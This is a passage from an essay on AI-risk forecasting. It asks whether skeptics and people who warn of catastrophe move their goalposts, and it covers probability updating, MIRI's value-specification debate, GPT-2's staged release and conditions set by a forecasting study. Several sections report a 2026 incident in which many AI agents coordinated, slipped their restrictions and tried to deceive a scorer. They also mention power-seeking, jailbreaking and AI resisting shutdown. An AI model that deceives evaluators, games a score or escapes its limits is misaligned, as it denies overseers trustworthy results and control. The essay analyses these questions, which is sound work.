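Skeptics needn't wait for the official finding before changing their estimates. Suppose a skeptic gave the group's median answers, with a 1% chance of the finding and a risk of 1% if it came and 0.1% if it didn't. Her overall estimate should have been about 0.11%. If the events of 2026 persuade her that the finding now has a 30% chance, her estimate should be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or 0.37%, more than three times as high. The 30% is invented, and she may have a good reason to choose a lower figure. But if the events made her think the finding was any more likely, her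 own answers imply that her estimate should rise.

### Conditions that come true harmlessly

People who expect AI to be safe tend to imagine harmless versions of an alarming event, in which the criteria are "only technically true", as Rosenberg and colleagues put it. Another of the forecasting project's questions could easily have been resolved this way. It asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it showed at least one instance of "power-seeking behavior". OpenAI had used nearly the same phrase for o1's behavior in the misplaced-file incident, which it considered benign. If it had scrapped o1 for that reason, the answer might have been yes, but people would have learned little about the risk of catastrophe. Another question asked for four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing the means that instrumental convergence predicts.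 Ume, a concerned participant, expected to learn little from it because such behavior is "not very difficult to demonstrate". Another participant, Wesley, thought the answer depended entirely on who was judging, which made his forecast "essentially meaningless".

When a skeptic says in advance what her estimate of the risk from AI would be after some event, her answer is an average over mild and serious versions of that event. Suppose she thinks that 95% of the ways an AI might escape from a test are harmless and would leave her estimate at 0.1%, while the other 5% would raise it to 5%. Asked in advance about an escape, she should say about 0.35%. If an escape then happens and proves serious, she should raise her estimate to 5%, despite her earlier answer of 0.35%. If it proves harmless, she can stay at 0.1% without having moved her goalposts.

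She has to decide which kind of escape it was, and her expectation that AI is safe will influence the decision. Some influence is proper, because when the facts are unclear, someone with good reasons to expect harmless escapes should lean toward thinking that this was one. But she can't then cite the escape as further proof that AI is harmless, since she classified it as harmless because she already believed that.

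New facts make the classification less subjective. In July, people could think that one system had tried to copy an answer sheet. By the end of August they knew about the 1,200 agents, the messages and the attempts to deceive the scorer, and anyone who had been calm because they believed the simpler story had to reconsider. Newton responded in Platformer with *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

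Newport's response is more revealing, because he had called the event unsurprising. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he first explained the "swarm" as a standard way of dividing a long job into shorter prompts. On September 1 he added a correction, saying that METR's report implied many hundreds of independent agents. He wrote that the model's training in cooperation might have made their communication "somewhat expected", but he also called the messages between unrelated agents the most unexpected part of the incident. He still rejected claims that the machines were plotting, noting that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer and may echo the science fiction in its training data.

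But he no longer told readers that there was little to worry about. He wanted companies to stop running such agents unsupervised and regulators to impose strong constraints and strict liability for the damage. He still attributed the danger to companies connecting unpredictable systems to powerful tools, but he now treated it as more serious. Another skeptic, Higgins (2026), did not change his view. Three months after the attack, he wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents "were not properly restricted" and that the panic had come from believing the industry's story. He is probably right about the restrictions, but METR's investigators had by then described what the agents did once they were loose, and a missing restriction doesn't explain why the agents tried to deceive the scorer.

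## Whether the same standard applies to those who warn of catastrophe

Skeptics can also accuse those who warn of catastrophe of moving their goalposts. Someone warns that a coming AI will be dangerous, the AI arrives, nothing terrible happens, and they repeat the warning about the next one. If Higgins has to explain why OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer, people who expect catastrophe also have to explain why hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots for years without a catastrophe.

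The four-part test needs only one change to cover people who warn of catastrophe. The skeptic's condition for alarm is replaced with a condition for reassurance, which is an event that a worried person said in advance would make her less worried. She moves the goalposts if that event happens and she quietly asks for something more reassuring.

### Being right about the machine

The friend who showed the skeptic a program-writing AI was right that AI would learn to program. If passing the test doesn't show that AI is dangerous, his correct prediction doesn't show it either, though he may feel that it makes him right about the danger too.

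The Forecasting Research Institute raises the same problem about its 2023 study of skeptical and concerned forecasters. It leaves open how far people should trust a group's estimate of the risk by 2100 if that group proves mostly right about AI in 2030. Suppose an undecided reader trusts both groups equally and averages their final medians, 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics, to get about 10%. If the concerned group then does so well on the 2030 questions that she trusts it three times as much as the skeptics, her average rises to 15%, though she has learned nothing about what a superhuman AI would do. The increase makes sense only if people who forecast AI's abilities well also judge its dangers well, and the 2022 tournament produced no evidence of that.

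A forecaster deserves more credit if the same reasoning produced their predictions about AI's capabilities and its dangers. The AI Futures Project argued that training on long tasks would make AI both more capable and more likely to pursue success in unintended ways. If both happen, each outcome supports the reasoning behind the other prediction. Someone who only extrapolated a trend in capabilities and separately feared the result doesn't deserve this extra credit.

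The concerned forecasters would also have trouble claiming credit for the capability forecasts. The skeptics thought AI was slightly more likely to write long, bug-free programs by 2030 than the concerned forecasters did, and twice as likely to solve a famous mathematical problem.

When a chatbot proves harmless, people who warn of catastrophe may say that it was never the kind of machine they feared. A skeptic may defend herself in the same way when an AI passes an exam, by saying that she never considered passing it a reason for alarm. Whether either defense holds depends on what the speaker said before the event.

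### Did anyone say that AI wouldn't understand us?

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and starts with Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The essay imagines a man in a wheelchair who has a device that brings about any outcome he specifies. His mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

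GPT-4 would be unlikely to suggest blowing up the building. In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make MIRI's writers somewhat more hopeful. He distinguished understanding human values from caring about them, and placed a third problem, value identification, between the two. To solve it, people need an explicit way to tell good outcomes from bad that they could give a machine as its goal. An AI that understands human values but lies or stays silent doesn't give them one.

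Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to have trouble understanding values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. But he thought MIRI had expected value identification to be hard. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". A year later, he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. By contrast, GPT-4 generally did what people meant, and Barnett thought it could judge outcomes nearly as well as an ordinary person.

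Yudkowsky replied beneath Barnett's essay that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because people would have to get all of it into the AI's goals. He compared an AI's knowledge of human values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which help a little but aren't the hard part of building it. In May 2024 he added a note to his old essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it and pointing out that the device in the story isn't an AI.

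Narayanan and Kapoor can also say "That was never the claim" about exam results, and the defense has to pass the same check in both cases. MIRI's writers can show that they said it early. In a 2017 technical agenda that Barnett himself quotes, MIRI wrote that an AI smart enough to work out its makers' goals won't necessarily pursue them. But MIRI also wrote there that spelling out those intentions for a machine was "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". MIRI had described two hard problems, and GPT-4 seemed to be progress on the second.

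The harder MIRI's writers had thought that problem was, the more this should have reduced their worry. Suppose a good outcome requires people to identify the right values and also to make AI care about them, and someone gives the second a 10% chance. If she gave the first a 50% chance and treats the two as independent, she put the chance of success at 5%. If she concludes from GPT-4 that the first problem is solved, her estimate of success rises to 10% and the danger falls from 95% to 90%. If she had always been 95% sure that people would solve the first problem, the danger falls only from 90.5% to 90%. She is then like the risk skeptic who hears that powerful AI is near and becomes barely more worried.

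Yudkowsky did report a change. He said that language models ending up at the center of advanced AI would be a small reason for hope, but that the rise of deep learning, the method behind them, is a huge reason for pessimism because nobody can easily see how such systems work. Skeptics make a similar move when they lower their estimates of conditional risk as AI improves, and the same objection applies to both. Deep learning was already hard to understand before GPT-4, so anyone who had taken that into account can't use it again to offset the good news.

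His colleague Rob Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would become so good with language before it could match people at science. The skeptic's concession to her friend about the program-writing AI was also about capability.

The accusation of moving the goalposts is strongest when MIRI's side argues that human-level moral judgment isn't enough because a superintelligence will find extreme plans that no ordinary question covers. Barnett thought this standard was unreasonable and inconsistent with the original essay, which speaks of capturing the judgments that "you would make". But the essay also warns that a sufficiently intelligent genie would do things nobody would think of. The high standard was already there in 2007, though nobody could have said when an AI had met it. The charge fails because there was no clear condition to change, which is a weakness of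 the essay.

The argument about what MIRI once wrote matters less than whether GPT-4's abilities help anyone control a more powerful AI. Someone on MIRI's side replied that asking GPT-4 what is good is like dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers, which is easy but doesn't solve alignment. A commenter objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas people could build a language model into the AI to examine every decision.

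Bensinger also argued that training corrects an AI's beliefs more reliably than its goals, because false beliefs make its predictions fail, while an AI with the wrong goals can predict just as well. Another commenter answered that developers can penalize bad behavior in training just as they penalize bad predictions. The Hugging Face attack offers some support for both views. The agents' attempts to fool the scorer look like understanding without caring. But the agents were also chasing a score, so better scoring might have taught them better habits.

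In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4's good behavior doesn't show that AI smarter than people will be easy to align, though he considers it significant evidence. His argument can't support much more than that. Someone who accepts this can still worry about catastrophe, but can't consistently call the evidence worthless.

### The model OpenAI held back

Skeptics have a simpler example of a warning that was followed by little harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could produce a page or more of coherent text, and declined to publish the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), co-written by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, warned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce spam and abusive or faked posts.

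OpenAI called its decision to withhold the text generator an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to give people more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI didn't declare the model too dangerous for the world, nor did it predict extinction or an AI that people couldn't control.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8% of the full size and the second about a quarter. OpenAI also gave selected partners access to the larger versions. In a follow-up report summarized in *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI said it had found no malicious uses of the versions then available. Five other groups had reproduced the complete model by then. OpenAI planned to publish it in the coming months unless the smaller versions caused trouble.

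OpenAI said what it feared, looked for it, and relaxed its restrictions when it didn't find it, so it didn't move the goalposts here. But finding no malicious use was also slight evidence that the fear had been exaggerated. If spammers had used GPT-2, OpenAI could have cited them in support of its caution, so their absence should count slightly against it. Suppose OpenAI had given even odds that models like GPT-2 would be a serious tool for abuse, and expected an early search to find malicious use 30% of the time if they were and 5% if they weren't. Finding none should have lowered its estimate from 50% to about 42%.

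The fall is small because the released versions were weak and the search was short. OpenAI might add that its caution prevented the abuse, but this is less convincing once five other groups have the full model.

Skeptics can learn little about superhuman AI from this episode, because the warning that failed was about spam, not extinction. By the same reasoning, people who fear extinction can't claim vindication when AI-written spam does arrive.

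### What would reassure the worried

The concerned forecasters in the 2023 study recorded, with numbers, what would reassure them. One condition was that by 2030 no evaluator had found the self-replication abilities that would have alarmed the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group would then be less worried, because AI would have improved for years without such abilities appearing.

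Those who warn of catastrophe would not be much less worried after a clean record until 2030. Someone who gave the group's median answers should start with a risk of about 23.3% and fall only to 22.78% after a clean record, which she already expected. On a ten-minute version of nearly the same question, the group's median risk given a clean record had been 12%. A skeptic who remembers only the quick answers will expect the group's estimate to fall much more in 2030 than the considered answers imply.

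One concerned participant, whom the report calls Xander, considered the study's hypothetical year in which world output grew by more than 15%. He thought growth that fast would mean that AGI, and almost certainly superintelligence, had arrived. He would be somewhat reassured if humanity survived such a year, writing, "I'd go down to maybe 25%".

Xander's reasoning is sound if he expects much of the danger to come soon after superintelligence does. If he put the total risk at 40% (an invented figure), with half of it in the first year, humanity would have an 80% chance of surviving that year and a 20% chance of surviving it only to meet catastrophe later. The risk remaining after the first year would then be 20% divided by 80%, or 25%. If the boom comes, everyone lives through it, and Xander still says 40%, he should explain why. The group as a whole didn't promise to lower its estimate. Its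 median risk was 26% if the boom happened and 19.75% if it didn't, so a skeptic can't hold the others to what Xander said.

Other events would have reassured the group much more. If someone built a useful language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 8%, compared with about 24% if nobody did. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, their median estimate would be 2%. The participants gave these events chances of only 10% and 5%. The concerned team would also choose the experts who judged the solution, so an outsider might not consider the verdict independent.

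The condition about a nonviolent model resembles one that Vojta Kovarik set in the discussion of Barnett's essay. He said he would change his view if developers could make language models impossible to "jailbreak", or trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters. Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but wanted evidence that this would survive pressure. GPT-4's usual good behavior met neither condition. However, both conditions date from after its release, so they aren't evidence of what anyone would have said before seeing it. They are more useful for judging how people who worry about AI respond to later models.

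Worried people sometimes become less worried. During the study, one concerned participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. No skeptic could have dropped by 30 percentage points, because none started above 3%.

### Reasons to treat the two sides differently

Someone might accept all of this and still think that a mistaken skeptic deserves more blame than a mistaken alarmist. If the skeptic is wrong, everyone may die, while a false alarm costs money and delays some useful products. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the 2023 skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to name precaution among the best arguments for concern. One skeptic thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

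But the harm an error would do affects what people should do, not how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a precaution does one unit of harm and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that does 1,000. It is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, so someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both take it. This is a good argument for precautions, but it gives no reason to believe the 20% estimate. False alarms can also do a lot of harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-2 announcement that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* still defended the company, because developers have to consider misuse before they release a model. If the danger weren't real, a delay of some months would do fairly little harm, but a permanent ban would do a lot.

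Another difference is that human extinction can happen only once. A skeptic can point to every year in which it didn't happen, but nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of it. It would therefore be unfair to demand a record of past extinctions before taking a warning seriously. Still, many of the steps toward such a catastrophe could happen repeatedly. An AI might deceive its makers, steal computing power or resist being switched off, and people who expect these things to come first can check whether they do.

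Some people expect a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, so they can consistently say that years without incidents are poor evidence of safety. But they can't then treat every incident of bad behavior as what they predicted. If they expected the AI to hide its intentions, open misbehavior should at least partly surprise them.

The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. The skeptics in the study noted that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence from anyone predicting its end. The concerned group noted that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction, and wanted strong evidence from anyone promising that AI more intelligent than humans would be safe.

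Both sides support their starting points by counting the steps an outcome would require. Several skeptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. Yael, a concerned participant, replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many separate things would have to go right. If catastrophe requires ten independent steps, each 80% likely, its probability is about 11%. If safety requires ten such steps, the probability of catastrophe is about 89%. The multiplication is the same in both cases, so it can't show which list of steps is correct.

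A burden of proof is still useful when someone must decide before the evidence is in. It seems reasonable to put it on a company that wants to release a system it can't control, and on a government that wants to outlaw a system nobody has shown to be harmful. In both cases, everyone in the dispute should still say what would change their mind.

| After AI passes a threshold | May claim | May not claim |
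|---|---|---|
| A skeptic who never tied the threshold to danger | "That was never my condition," if earlier statements bear this out | That failure would have been reassuring but success means nothing |
| A skeptic who said it was too early to worry | To have another reason for calm, and to say what it is | That dangerous AI is as far off as before |
| A person who predicted the success and fears catastrophe | To have been right about what AI can do | To have been proved right about catastrophe |
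| A person who fears catastrophe and sees no harm follow | That the warning concerned more powerful systems, if earlier statements bear this out | That harm would have supported the warning but its absence means nothing |
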